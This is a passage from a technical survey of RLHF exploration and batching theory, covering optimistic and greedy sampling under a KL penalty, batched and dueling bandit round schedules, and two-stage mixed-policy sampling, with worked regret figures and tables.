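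V(r) needs a zero point for rewards, as the pessimistic bounds do, so the method subtracts the average reward of a fixed calibration policy. This also simplifies the training loss. In DPO's formula for the reward, the term that depends only on the prompt is β log Z(x), and its average is the value of the best policy. The subtraction cancels the Z terms, so V(r) becomes −β times the average of log(π/π_ref) over the calibration policy's responses. Online training is then DPO plus a term that makes those responses less likely, and offline training is DPO plus a term that makes them more likely. Neither needs a separate reward model, an ensemble or a covariance matrix.

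Cen and colleagues prove that both uses match the rates of their counterparts in standard reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues, who developed a similar method at the same time, point out that the online guarantee holds only for linear rewards and contains a factor exponential in 1/β.

### When optimism labels the wrong pair

That exponential factor reflects a limitation of the method, not just of the proof. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, construct a case in which the online method of Cen and colleagues fails for an exponentially long time. The method draws both responses from the current policy, but its optimism concerns how each response compares with the calibration policy. Comparing two uncertain responses with each other may not show how either compares with that policy.

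The case has no prompt and three responses, one good (reward 1) and two bad (reward 0). The reference policy produces each response a third of the time, and the calibration policy produces the good one more than half the time. The method starts from the reference policy and collects one comparison per update.

The first pair leaves out the good response with probability 4/9. The label then gives information only about the difference between the two bad ones, and the extra term determines the rest of the fit. That term is largest when the fitted reward is 0 for the good response and R, the highest reward allowed, for one of the bad ones. The next policy therefore gives the good response with probability at most 1/(2 + e^(R/β)), so the next pair almost certainly leaves it out too. Li and Yan prove that, when R/β is at least 3, there is at least a 16% chance that the gap stays at 1/2 or more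 for ½e^(R/β) comparisons. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this is about 11,000 comparisons, and the regret grows linearly throughout.

A batched schedule would almost always avoid this failure. If the first round has ten pairs from the reference policy, there is only a 0.03% chance that none of them includes the good response. The proof would also fail if the data included a few static comparisons with the good response. But good responses can be much rarer than one in three. If only one in 10,000 samples from the reference policy is good, a round of 1,000 pairs has an 82% chance of including none.

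### Greedy sampling under a KL penalty

Wu and colleagues prove that a greedy algorithm achieves logarithmic regret under a KL penalty without optimism. Their algorithm is Option I of Xiong and colleagues with m = 1 and no static dataset.

The proof uses the penalty in two places. First, the penalty limits the gap of the greedy policy to at most 1/β times the average squared error of the fitted reward. Without it, the gap can be as large as the error itself. After n informative labels, the squared error is of order d/n, which sums to d log N over N labels, whereas the error itself is of order √(d/n), which sums to √(dN). Second, the penalty keeps every candidate policy within a factor e^(1/β) of the reference policy, so labelling the reference policy's responses also provides some coverage of every policy that could be optimal.

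The resulting regret bound is of order

e^(1/β) × d_E × log(M × N/δ).

M is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The eluder dimension d_E takes the place of d and measures how many comparisons in a row can each reveal something that the earlier ones did not. Wu and colleagues present the factor e^(1/β) as a consequence of dropping optimism. With β = 0.1, d_E = 10 and the remaining constants set to 1, it takes 3.3 million comparisons for the bound to fall below N, which is roughly the regret of learning nothing.

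Xie and colleagues prove that sampling without deliberate exploration can fail for a long time when β is small. They consider iterated DPO, with both responses sampled from the current policy, in a problem with only two possible responses, where the reference policy rarely gives the better one. With constant probability, every policy trained during the first ½e^(1/(8β)) comparisons has a gap of at least 1/8. This is consistent with the logarithmic bound, because the factor e^(1/β) in that bound is larger than the number of comparisons for which the failure lasts.

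How much these results matter depends on β relative to the reward range. The table assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

| β | Proven failure without exploration (Xie and colleagues) | Proven failure with optimism (Li and Yan) | Factor in the greedy regret bound (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | not covered | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 1 comparison | 11,000 comparisons | 22,000 |
| 0.02 | 259 comparisons | 2.6 × 10²¹ comparisons | 5.2 × 10²¹ |

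Li and Yan cite β values of 0.01 to 0.02 as the best for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Wu and colleagues ran their simulations at β = 1, with six responses and five-dimensional features. Greedy sampling accumulated only slightly more regret than two optimistic variants, but theory predicts little difference at that β, where the factor is 2.7. The simulations therefore don't test greedy sampling at the smaller β values that developers use.

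Xie and colleagues' own method is a better argument for optimism. It samples one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, as greedy sampling does, and adds to the DPO loss a term that lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses. They report a guarantee that avoids factors exponential in 1/β and does not depend on how well the starting model covers good responses. The guarantee still includes a factor exponential in the reward range, which is harmless if rewards really lie between 0 and 1.

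### Different responses of similar quality

Rewards often span a much wider range. If a question has one correct answer, labellers will prefer it nearly every time, so the reward difference is large and each label carries little information. That information is proportional to the slope of the logistic curve, which is 0.25 at a difference of 0, 0.045 at 3 and 0.0066 at 5. A comparison at a difference of 5 therefore gives about 1/38 as much information as one between equally good responses with the same feature difference. The two count equally in the covariance matrix Σ, and the constant γ compensates by applying the smallest slope to every comparison.

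This is a problem for every method that takes its second response from the reference policy. In Li and Yan's example, one poor response has reward 0 and two good ones have rewards R and R − 2. The reference policy almost always gives the poor one. With R = 10, the best response loses to the poor one about once in 22,000 comparisons and the second-best about once in 3,000, so thousands of labels barely distinguish the two good responses. In a direct comparison the best response would win 88% of the time, and a few dozen labels would be enough to tell which is better. Li and Yan prove that an optimistic method with this sampling can keep a gap of at least 0.01 for min(κ, ½e^R) comparisons, where 1/κ is the probability that the reference policy gives each good response. However, they prove this only with probability 1/64, and the example needs a reward range of at least 2.

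Li and Yan remove the exponential factors by comparing the current policy with the previous one and measuring optimism relative to the current policy instead of a fixed one. Both policies improve over time, so the comparisons stay close. The regret is of order κ^β × N^((β+1)/(β+2)), times a polynomial in the number of responses, R and log N. At β = 0.1, the power of N is 0.52, and a κ of 10,000 contributes a factor of only 2.5. They conjecture that the exponential factors can't be removed without a slower rate in N. Their theorem covers a single prompt with a finite list of responses, and a language model has so many possible responses that a bound polynomial in their number is not useful. The sampling rule is easy to adopt in batches, because the developer already has the previous round's model.

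Earlier the same year, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) had removed the exponential dependence on the reward range R in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. They keep the second policy fixed for a stage, replace it with the policy that the stage produced, and repeat for about R stages. Each stage gains at least a constant amount of reward over its second policy until that policy is good enough for close comparisons. The method needs on the order of dR⁷/ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors. An older regret bound with a factor of e^R corresponds to a factor of e^(2R) in the number of labels, so the improvement begins only at fairly large ranges. At R = 5, R⁷ is about 78,000 and e^(2R) is about 22,000, while at R = 10 they are 10 million and about 485 million. The theorem assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features and that β shrinks faster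 than 1/√N.

The most recent proposal puts the optimism entirely in the second response. In Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, the first response a is the best one under the fitted reward r̂. The algorithm then searches over every response b and every reward r that fits the labels nearly as well as r̂, and maximises

r̂(b) + 2 × [(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) − (r(a) − r(b))].

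The first part favours a good second response, and the second part favours one whose reward relative to a is much higher under some plausible reward function than under r̂. Zhang and colleagues count the regret of both responses, even for a developer who cares only about the first, because two nearly optimal responses have similar rewards, which makes comparing them informative.

For linear rewards between −S and S, the regret in Zhang and colleagues' analysis is of order d√(SN) + d²S²/σ′(2S)², where N is the number of comparisons and σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. The factor 1/σ′(2S)², which grows exponentially with S, appears only in the second term, and that term does not grow with N beyond logarithmic factors. Although they call the second term lower-order, it is the larger of the two until N is very large. With d = 10 and the constants set to 1, the first term overtakes it at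 about 820,000 comparisons when S = 1, and at about 3 × 10²¹ when S = 5. The analysis has no KL penalty and requires an exact search over all responses and plausible rewards.

Chen and colleagues compared two sources for the second response when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three rounds of iterated DPO, using a reward model in place of human labellers. After the second round, the win rate was about 87% with either source. After the third, it was 91.2% when both responses came from the current policy and 89.4% when one came from the original model. They also describe a much larger difference in average reward, but their table lists the higher third-round reward for pairs that included a response from the original model. This contradicts both their text and their main results, so the two entries are probably swapped.

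In the same setting, adding optimism raised the win rate less than adding a round did. On held-out prompts, plain iterated DPO reached a win rate of 72.4% after three rounds, Xie and colleagues' method 73.0%, and Chen and colleagues' own method 73.3%. Each of the last two rounds raised plain DPO's win rate by 4 to 6 points. The optimistic methods also produced slightly longer responses. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the exploration term, which rewards length by lowering the probability of the second policy's responses.

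## How many rounds match continuous updating in standard bandit theory

Xiong and colleagues' Option II takes 36 rounds with ten features. Bandit theory gives much smaller numbers of rounds for a simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit. A learner chooses N times among K options, and each choice returns a noisy reward whose average depends only on the option. There is no KL penalty, so an option's gap is how far its average reward falls below the best option's. A learner that updates after every reward can keep its worst-case regret to the order of √(KN). Ignoring K and constants, that is 1,000 for a million labels. If the rewards arrive only at the end of each of B rounds, how large must B be to achieve the same order of regret?

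### Why the rounds should grow

In *Batched Bandit Problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016) answer this question for two options. Their learner splits each round evenly between the options and compares the average rewards when the round ends. If the difference is too large to be chance, it uses the better option for all the remaining choices. If no difference that large has appeared when the last round begins, it uses the option with the higher average for that round. Rewards from the last round come too late to affect any choice, so B rounds allow only B − 1 updates. A developer can think of the last round as the release to users.

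To find the best round lengths, let t_j be the total number of labels by the end of round j, and let Δ be the gap between the two options. Telling the options apart takes roughly 1/Δ² labels. The learner starts round j with t_(j−1) labels, so the gap that causes the most regret is one slightly too small to detect with them, about 1/√t_(j−1). The learner then keeps splitting its choices between the two options until t_j, which adds regret of about t_j/√t_(j−1). In the first round, it has no labels and the gap could be as large as 1, so the regret is about t₁.

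The round with the largest cost determines the worst case, and moving labels out of that round reduces it. *Batched Nonparametric Bandits via k-Nearest Neighbor UCB* (2025) gives the same reasoning for a more general problem: no single round should dominate the regret. Setting every cost to the same value a gives

t₁ = a, and t_j = a × √t_(j−1) for later rounds.

So t₂ = a^(3/2), t₃ = a^(7/4), and in general t_B = a^(2−2^(1−B)). All N labels have arrived by the end of round B, so

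a = N^(1/(2−2^(1−B))),

which is the order of the worst-case regret. The table works this out for N = 1,000,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Rounds | Total labels at the end of each round | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000; 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,680; 139,000; 1,000,000 | 2,680 |
| 4 | 1,580; 63,100; 398,000; 1,000,000 | 1,580 |
| 5 | 1,250; 44,200; 263,000; 640,000; 1,000,000 | 1,250 |
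| Continuous updating | – | 1,000 |

With N labels collected in B rounds, the regret exceeds √N by a factor of N^(1/(2^(B+1)−2)). Each extra round roughly halves that exponent, and the factor becomes a constant once 2^B reaches about log N. Matching continuous updating to within a constant factor therefore takes about log₂ log N rounds, which is 3.8 for a million labels and 4.8 for a trillion.

No schedule can do much better. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extends Perchet and colleagues' theorem to K options, where the regret gains a factor of √K, and proves a matching lower bound for any schedule fixed in advance. Choosing each round's size after seeing earlier results could improve on that bound by at most a factor of order B². The extension also removes the theorem's requirement that 2^B ≤ log(2N)/6, which even two rounds satisfy only if N is above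 13 billion.

Rounds of equal size do far worse than growing ones, although clinical trials often use them. With five equal rounds and a million labels, the first round gives 100,000 labels to the worse option, however obvious the difference is. The first round of the growing schedule gives it about 600. Equal rounds would bring the regret down to the order of √N only if each contained about 1,000 labels, so the learner would need about 1,000 rounds.

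For the 52,000 new labels in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, a four-round growing schedule would have rounds of about 330, 5,600, 19,300 and 26,800 labels. This schedule aims for low regret. If there were only two options, a developer who cares only about the final gap could use a single round, because after an even split the expected loss from picking the wrong option is at most of order 1/√N.

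### Matching continuous updating on easy problems

A schedule that is good in the worst case can be wasteful when the options are easy to tell apart. If the gap is 1, a continuously updating learner has regret of order log N, or about 14 for a million labels. The first round of the five-round schedule alone adds about 600 to the regret.

To stay close to continuous updating at every gap, the rounds should grow by a constant factor q = N^(1/B). Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*, give a short proof for K options. In round i, the learner tries every surviving option about q^i times, then drops those that are clearly worse than the best. An option with gap Δ survives a round only if it has had at most 8 log(2KNB)/Δ² trials by then. Its total can grow by a factor of only about q before the next check, so it gets at most about q times as many trials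 as it needed. Multiplying by the gap and adding up the options gives

regret ≤ 9 × N^(1/B) × log(2KNB) × Σ 1/Δ_i.

Continuous updating achieves the same order of regret without the factor N^(1/B). For a million labels, this factor is 1,000 with two rounds, 100 with three, 32 with four and 10 with six. With fourteen rounds, or about log N, it falls to 2.7. Gao and colleagues prove that the factor is unavoidable up to logarithmic terms, so matching continuous updating at every gap takes at least on the order of log N/log log N rounds.

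*Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (Ren, Jin and Xu, 2024) gives an algorithm that achieves the best possible regret with only three rounds as N goes to infinity, and proves that no algorithm can do so with fewer. This is compatible with the result above because Gao and colleagues take the hardest gap for each N, while Ren and colleagues fix the problem and then let N grow, so eventually even a tiny share of the labels is enough to identify the best option. For finite N, their algorithm needs about log log N rounds to match the best worst-case regret and about log N to match the best regret for a fixed gap.

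All these results assume that average rewards never change. If rewards can change arbitrarily over time, Esfandiari and colleagues prove that the regret is at least of order N/B. Matching continuous updating then takes about √(N/K) rounds, or about 700 for two options and a million labels. This is an extreme case, because labellers' preferences do drift, but surely not in the worst possible way.

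In simulations by Gao and colleagues, four rounds nearly matched a standard algorithm that updates after every choice. The simulations used 50,000 choices among three options with average rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The worst-case schedule usually had lower regret than either rounds of equal size or rounds growing by a constant factor.

Perchet and colleagues compared five-round schedules with UCB2, an algorithm that updates about log N times. With normally distributed rewards and 10,000 to 40,000 choices, five rounds of increasing size had lower regret than UCB2, which used about 50 rounds. UCB2 generally did better in the other simulations, except when rewards had heavy tails. But in a health study that measures outcomes after six months, UCB2's extra rounds could make the study last 28 years, compared with 18 months for the worst-case schedule. Both sets of simulations have only two or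 three options and no features, so they don't test how well a few rounds work when each label has to inform the estimates for many different responses.

### Comparisons in place of rewards

In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options and sees only which one wins, much as in RLHF. The margin ε_j of option j is the probability that the best option beats it, minus 1/2, and ε_min is the smallest positive margin. Each comparison adds the average margin of its two options to the regret.

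*Batched Dueling Bandits* (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2022) analyses this problem under two assumptions. The weaker one requires only a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other more than half the time. The stronger one requires a consistent ranking, which means that if A ranks above B and B above C, two conditions hold. A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and as B beats C (strong stochastic transitivity), and A's margin over C, measured as its win rate minus 50%, must be no larger than the other two margins combined (the stochastic triangle inequality). The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions. For example, if A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each, the conditions require A to beat C between 73% and 96% of the time, and Bradley–Terry gives 88%.

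If we assume only that a Condorcet winner exists, the algorithm compares every pair of surviving options in each round and drops any option that clearly loses to another. If the options also have a consistent ranking, it can save comparisons by testing the survivors against a candidate from a small random set. The table gives the regret bounds without their constants.

| Assumption | Rounds used | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound for any algorithm with B rounds |
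|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | B | K² × N^(1/B) × log N / ε_min | K × N^(1/B) / (B² × ε_min) |
| Consistent ranking | 2B + 1 | K × B × N^(1/B) × log N / ε_min | K × N^(1/B) / (B² × ε_min) |

The factor N^(1/B) is the same as for numerical rewards, so comparisons do not in themselves change how the number of rounds scales with N. The assumption about preferences mainly affects the penalty for having many options. Exploiting a consistent ranking also takes extra rounds. For a million labels, bringing N^(1/B) down to 10 takes 13 rounds with this algorithm and six with the all-pairs one.

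Later that year, the same researchers reduced the regret that comes from having many options in *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022). Their algorithm, C2B, assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists. In each round it picks as its candidate the option that has clearly beaten the most others. It compares each option the candidate has beaten only with the candidate, and every other option with all the surviving options. The true winner soon becomes the candidate, and after that most comparisons add little regret. With log N rounds and fixed margins, the regret is of order K² log² K + K log N, compared with K² log N for the all-pairs algorithm.

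The improvement is asymptotic. Ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller after a few hundred comparisons with 10 options, but only after about 2 billion with 100 options. The bound also contains a term K² × N^(2/B), which makes it weak for only a few rounds. In experiments on several real-world datasets, C2B with about log N rounds performed almost as well as algorithms that update after every comparison. These experiments support the log N result, but not the use of only four or five rounds.

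### Updating when the data have changed enough

Each comparison in RLHF uses a new prompt, and the labels must generalise across prompts through features. The nearest bandit model is the linear contextual bandit. At each step, the learner sees a set of candidates, each with d features, and picks one. The reward is again linear in the features.

A learner in this setting can update at fixed times or when the data have changed enough. The usual trigger is the determinant of the covariance matrix Σ, which grows as the data cover more directions. The learner updates when the determinant exceeds 1 + C times its value at the last update. Until then, using the old Σ instead of the current one increases the uncertainty u(z) in any direction by at most a constant factor, √(1 + C). The learner can check the trigger before any new labels arrive.

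Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, bound the number of such updates. For a one-step problem with features of length at most 1, it is at most

d/log(1 + C) × log(1 + N/(λd)).

With d = 10, λ close to 1 and a million labels, waiting for the determinant to double before each update (C = 1) gives at most 166 updates and increases the regret bound by 41%. Waiting for a tenfold increase gives at most 50 updates and makes the bound 3.2 times as large. The number of updates grows only logarithmically with N, but nearly in proportion to d. With 1,000 features and 52,000 labels, the limit at C = 1 is about 5,700 updates, or one every nine labels. A developer who retrains a language model at each update would need a far larger C to use this rule.

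The rule updates this often because the new labels might all lie in the same direction. If they are spread evenly over d = 10 directions, the determinant doubles when the number of labels grows by 7%, which reduces the uncertainty in each direction by only 3%.

*Batched Neural Bandits* (Gu, Karbasi and colleagues, 2021) compares equal rounds with the determinant rule for a neural network, without assuming that the prompts come from a fixed distribution. Equal rounds need about √N updates to match continuous updating, while the determinant rule needs a number that grows only logarithmically with N. In most of the experiments, both schedules had regret close to that of continuous updating and cut the number of updates and the running time about tenfold.

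### Why a fixed distribution of prompts helps

Gu and colleagues cite lower bounds for linear rewards showing that, if an adversary chooses the prompts, a fixed schedule needs a number of rounds that grows as √N to match continuous updating. Making later rounds longer doesn't help, because when N labels are split into B rounds, at least one round contains N/B labels or more, and an adversary can hold back one type of prompt until that round. The learner has no labels for that type until the round ends, so its regret is of order N/B. The determinant rule avoids this problem because the first few prompts of a new type increase the determinant sharply and trigger an update.

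If every prompt comes from the same distribution, a long round contains the same mix as the rounds before it. The learner has therefore already had a chance to explore the directions that matter, so a fixed schedule with about log log N updates is enough. Developers can usually arrange this for paid labelling by sampling prompts at random from one pool, but not for live traffic, which may change suddenly when a product launches in a new market.

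*Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* (Yu and Oh, 2026) gives the most practical algorithms of this kind. The simpler one, BLCE, has a fixed schedule. Its first round has √N/log₂ log₂ N labels, and round ℓ has about N^(1−2^(−ℓ))/log₂ log₂ N. A million labels take nine rounds, starting with 232 labels, then about 7,300 and 41,000, and rising to about 219,000 in the eighth. "About log log N" rounds can therefore mean twice as many as the two-option calculation suggests.

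After the first round, BLCE handles each new prompt as follows:

1. Use the estimates from all previous rounds to discard candidates that are clearly worse than the best one.
2. In the first part of the round, pick the remaining candidate with the largest uncertainty u. In the rest of the round, pick the one with the highest estimated reward.
3. Add the chosen candidate's features to Σ, so that the next choice takes this one into account.

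Step 3 needs no labels. Earlier algorithms with as few updates mostly fixed their selection rule at the start of each round, and had to solve a computationally demanding design problem to ensure the round covered enough directions. Like BLCE, a developer planning an RLHF batch can choose pairs one at a time, updating Σ after each, even if the labels come back weeks later.

The worst-case regret is of order d√N, or √(dN log K) when there are few candidates, up to further logarithmic factors. In simulations with 10,000 steps, BLCE and a variant that keeps the design problem had lower regret than every method Yu and Oh compared them with. With 100 candidates and 30 features, BLCE took 1.6 seconds on average, while an older method with a similar number of updates took about 50 minutes. The candidates were random vectors with numerical rewards. BLCE has to list every candidate for each prompt,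 so with a language model it could choose only among responses the developer had already sampled.

Yu and Oh say their proof for BLCE works under weaker conditions than independent prompts from one fixed distribution, but the conditions as printed appear to require this anyway. They make each round's prompts independent of the previous round's data and give neighbouring rounds the same distribution, which together mean that all rounds share one distribution.

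Another of their algorithms handles yes-or-no outcomes, modelling their probability with a curve such as the logistic. It would suit RLHF if labellers compared every chosen response with one fixed reference response, since each label would then be a win or a loss. It also needs only about log log N updates, and the main term of its regret is again of order d√N. But a second term contains e^(8S) × d² × N^(1/3), where S bounds the length of θ. With S = 1, d = 10 and a million labels, that term is about 30 million, far more than the regret of an algorithm that learns nothing.

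### Lazy updates with preference labels

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues apply the determinant rule to preference-based reinforcement learning, where people compare trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Their algorithm gathers unlabelled pairs of trajectories until the determinant has grown enough. It then picks the most informative pairs one at a time until labelling them would give as much information, measured by the determinant, as labelling every pair once. People can label the chosen pairs in parallel, and the algorithm then refits the reward.

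The regret bound is of order √((1 + C) × d³ × N) up to logarithmic factors, times a constant that depends on the slope of the logistic curve. The version of the algorithm with continuous updates has the same bound without the factor √(1 + C).

Over ten runs on Cartpole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the continuous version and two lazy versions all performed about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The lazy version that selected informative pairs did best and needed far fewer labels. This is encouraging, but Cartpole is a simple task and the labels were synthetic, computed from the task's true reward.

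For language models, the method doesn't reduce the main expense, which is policy training. It refits the reward rarely, but between refits it keeps drawing random rewards that are plausible given the data and trains a new policy for each one. In the Cartpole experiment, training each policy took 30 steps of PPO. With a large language model, training a new policy for every pair of responses would cost far more than the labels.

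### Tasks with several steps

Deployment efficiency is a more direct measure. Matsushima and colleagues (2020) use the term for learning a good policy while deploying only a few different policies to collect data, each of which can gather a large batch. Che describes nearly the same idea as a low-adaptive setting between offline and online learning.

In a task with several steps, even unlimited labels may not make up for too few rounds. Suppose a robot has to pass through ten rooms and can find each door's code only by trial and error. Until it learns the first code, almost all its data come from the first room. A huge batch might get it through one or two doors by luck, but it needs new rounds to get further, and the number of rounds grows with the number of rooms. Lower bounds on the number of deployments, such as those of Huang and colleagues (2022), concern multi-step tasks.

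Answering one prompt is a one-step problem, so this obstacle does not arise. Treating each token as a step makes no difference, because the text that results from adding a token is known in advance. A conversation with several turns is closer to the robot's task, since the user's next message depends on the model's answer and is not known in advance.

Even for a single prompt, a model can need several rounds if it rarely produces the best responses. When only one sample in 10,000 is good, the early rounds move the policy towards better responses, so that it can then sample them often enough for people to compare.

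## How many rounds are needed when the policy is penalised for leaving a reference model

With a KL penalty, the best policy is a mixture of responses, so a small error in the estimated rewards shifts the mixture only slightly, whereas without the penalty the same error can make the learner pick the wrong response. The gap between the learned policy and the best one therefore shrinks faster with the penalty as the learner collects labels, which changes how many rounds it needs to match continuous updating.

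### Why the gap shrinks like 1/n

For any policy π, the gap is exactly β times its divergence from the best policy:

J(π⋆) − J(π) = β × KL(π ‖ π⋆).

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) uses this identity to bound the gap by the squared error in the rewards. Suppose the reference policy uses styles A and B equally often, β = 0.1, and B's true reward is higher by 0.05. The best policy then uses B 62% of the time. Suppose the developer underestimates B's lead by 0.06 and so believes A is ahead by 0.01. Without a penalty, the developer would release A alone and lose 0.05, but with the penalty, the developer releases a mixture with 48% B and the gap is 0.0045. Halving the error raises B's share to 55% and reduces the gap to a quarter of that, 0.0011.

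The proof for greedy sampling relied on the general version of the bound, in which the gap is at most 1/β times the average squared error of the fitted reward. A lemma in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) tightens this by replacing the squared error with the variance of the error across responses to the same prompt, where the responses are sampled from a policy between the fitted one and the best one. The bound is quadratic in the error because J is flat at its maximum, so a small error has no first-order effect.

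With the penalty and a linear reward, the gap after n informative labels is about C/n, where C is of order d/β. If d = 10, β = 0.1 and the remaining constants are 1, then C = 100, so a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 labels and a gap of 0.005 takes 20,000. Without the penalty, the gap shrinks like √(d/n), and reaching 0.005 takes 400,000 labels.

The faster rate applies only once the gap is below β. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the number of samples any method needs is at least of order

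1/(ε × max(ε, β)),

times factors for the size of the problem. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 this expression is 1,000, compared with 10,000 for the usual 1/ε². At β = 0.02 it is 5,000, so the penalty saves only half. For a target gap larger than β it saves nothing.

Regret has a similar threshold. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced an optimistic algorithm whose regret grows logarithmically, and Wu and colleagues showed that greedy sampling can also achieve logarithmic regret. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, analyse a choice among K options with numerical rewards. If β is at least √(K/N), a learner that updates after every reward has regret of order (K/β) × log² N. If β is smaller, its regret is of order √(KN), up to logarithmic factors. Their lower bounds nearly match in both cases.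 For ten options and 52,000 labels the threshold is 0.014, within the range of 0.01 to 0.02 that Li and Yan cite for InstructGPT. A developer who uses β values that small can't count on logarithmic regret.

Raising β speeds up convergence, but to a policy with a lower reward. In the earlier example of a prompt with one good response that the reference policy gives 10% of the time, the best policy at β = 1 gives it only 23% of the time. A learner could reach that policy quickly and have almost no KL-penalised regret while still answering badly most of the time. Ji and colleagues also point out that logarithmic regret on the penalised objective need not mean low ordinary regret.

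All of this extends to penalties other than the KL divergence. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves a quadratic error bound for any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic. Its preference model also allows cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

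### Doubling the data each round

The 1/n rate can be used to estimate how many rounds are enough for low regret, though this estimate is not a published theorem. Suppose a policy trained on n labels has a gap of C/n. If the developer uses it to collect n more labels, that round adds n × C/n = C to the regret, whatever n is. Each round doubles the number of labels, so going from one label to N takes log₂ N rounds, and the total regret is C log₂ N. This is about 1/ln 2, or 1.44, times the regret of a learner that updated after every label, which would be about C ln N.

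More generally, a round that multiplies the number of labels by q adds C(q − 1) to the regret. For a given number of rounds, using the same factor in every round minimises the total regret. The table shows the regret from growing a dataset from 1,000 labels to a million.

| Growth per round | Rounds | Regret | Relative to continuous updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 17 | 8.5C | 1.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 10C | 1.4 |
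| 4 | 5 | 15C | 2.2 |
| 10 | 3 | 27C | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 999C | 145 |
| Continuous updating | – | 6.9C | 1 |

The table starts at 1,000 labels because, with d = 10 and β = 0.1, that is where C/n falls to β and the fast rate begins. If the developer collects the first 1,000 labels in one round from the reference policy, with a gap of up to 1, they can add as much as 1,000 to the regret, the same amount as all ten doublings together when C = 100. A static dataset with good coverage removes this initial regret and reduces the number of rounds needed. With 25,000 static comparisons and 52,000 new labels, two rounds, of 25,000 and 27,000 labels, give a regret of 1.5C. Continuous updating would give 1.1C and a single round 2.1C.

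In this calculation, a schedule needs a number of rounds proportional to log N to keep its regret within a constant factor of that of continuous updating. Without the penalty, log log N rounds are enough, as *Sequential Batch Learning in Finite-Action Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) proved for prompts drawn at random. The penalty doesn't make batching worse, but it lowers the regret of continuous updating from about √N to about log N, which a few rounds can't match.

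There appears to be no published bound on the number of rounds needed for low KL-penalised regret. In the nearest result, Lee and colleagues study a learner that explores for one phase and then commits to the policy it has learned. They prove a regret of order √(N/β), omitting factors for the problem's complexity and coverage. Two rounds give the same order. If the first round has t labels and a gap of at most 1, the regret is about t + CN/t, which reaches its minimum of 2√(CN) at t = √(CN).

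After N labels, the final gap is C/N whether the labels came in one round or twenty, as long as C stays the same. That requires the labelled pairs to cover the best policy's responses, and pairs from the reference policy may not cover them.

### Two-stage sampling

Zhao and colleagues show that a single intermediate update can solve this problem. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw m₁ prompts, sample two responses to each from the reference policy, and have people compare them.
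2. Fit the reward to these comparisons and compute the policy that maximises the fitted reward minus the KL penalty.
3. Draw m₂ new prompts, sample both responses from that policy, and have people compare them.
4. Refit the reward to all m₁ + m₂ comparisons and release the resulting policy.

They call this mixed-policy sampling because the last fit pools comparisons from two policies. Both responses in each comparison come from the same policy. The algorithm uses no optimism, pessimism or uncertainty width.

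The theorem measures coverage by a coefficient D². For any two candidate reward functions, the squared difference between them at one response can be divided by the variance of the difference over the reference policy's responses, ignoring any shift common to all responses to a prompt. D² is the largest value this ratio can take. If D² is small, two reward functions that agree on typical responses must also agree on unusual ones. With a linear reward, D² can be as low as order d. If each response has its own reward and the reference policy produces one of the responses once in 10,000 samples, D² is on the order of 10,000.

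Let R be the reward range. With probability at least 1 − 6δ, the released policy has a gap of order ε if

m₁ is of order (D²/β²) × e^R × L and m₂ is of order (1/(βε)) × e^R × L,

where L is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable reward functions divided by δ. The total is therefore of order max(D²/β², 1/(βε)), times e^R × L. For a linear reward, L is roughly d times a further logarithm. The table sets L to d = 10 and the other constants, including e^R, to 1.

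| D² | β | Target gap ε | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 250,000 | 50,000 |

The first stage has to bring the reward error below β at every response. An error of β changes exp(r/β) by a factor of at most e, and the normalising constant by at most the same factor. The fitted policy therefore gives every response a probability within a factor of e², or about 7, of its probability under the best policy. The developer can then sample the best policy's typical responses directly, however rare they were under the reference policy. The second stage only has to reduce the error on those responses, so its size doesn't depend on D².

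Coverage thus adds to the number of labels instead of multiplying it. Under a different coverage condition, which bounds how much more likely any nearby policy can make a response, Zhao and colleagues prove only a bound that multiplies the coverage coefficient by 1/(βε). The two coefficients measure different things, but suppose both are 1,000. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the sum is 1.1 million labels and the product is 100 million.

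Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For β below 1/4 and ε below 1/256, every algorithm faces some problem on which it needs at least on the order of

min(1/(βε), 1/ε²) × log(number of distinguishable reward functions)

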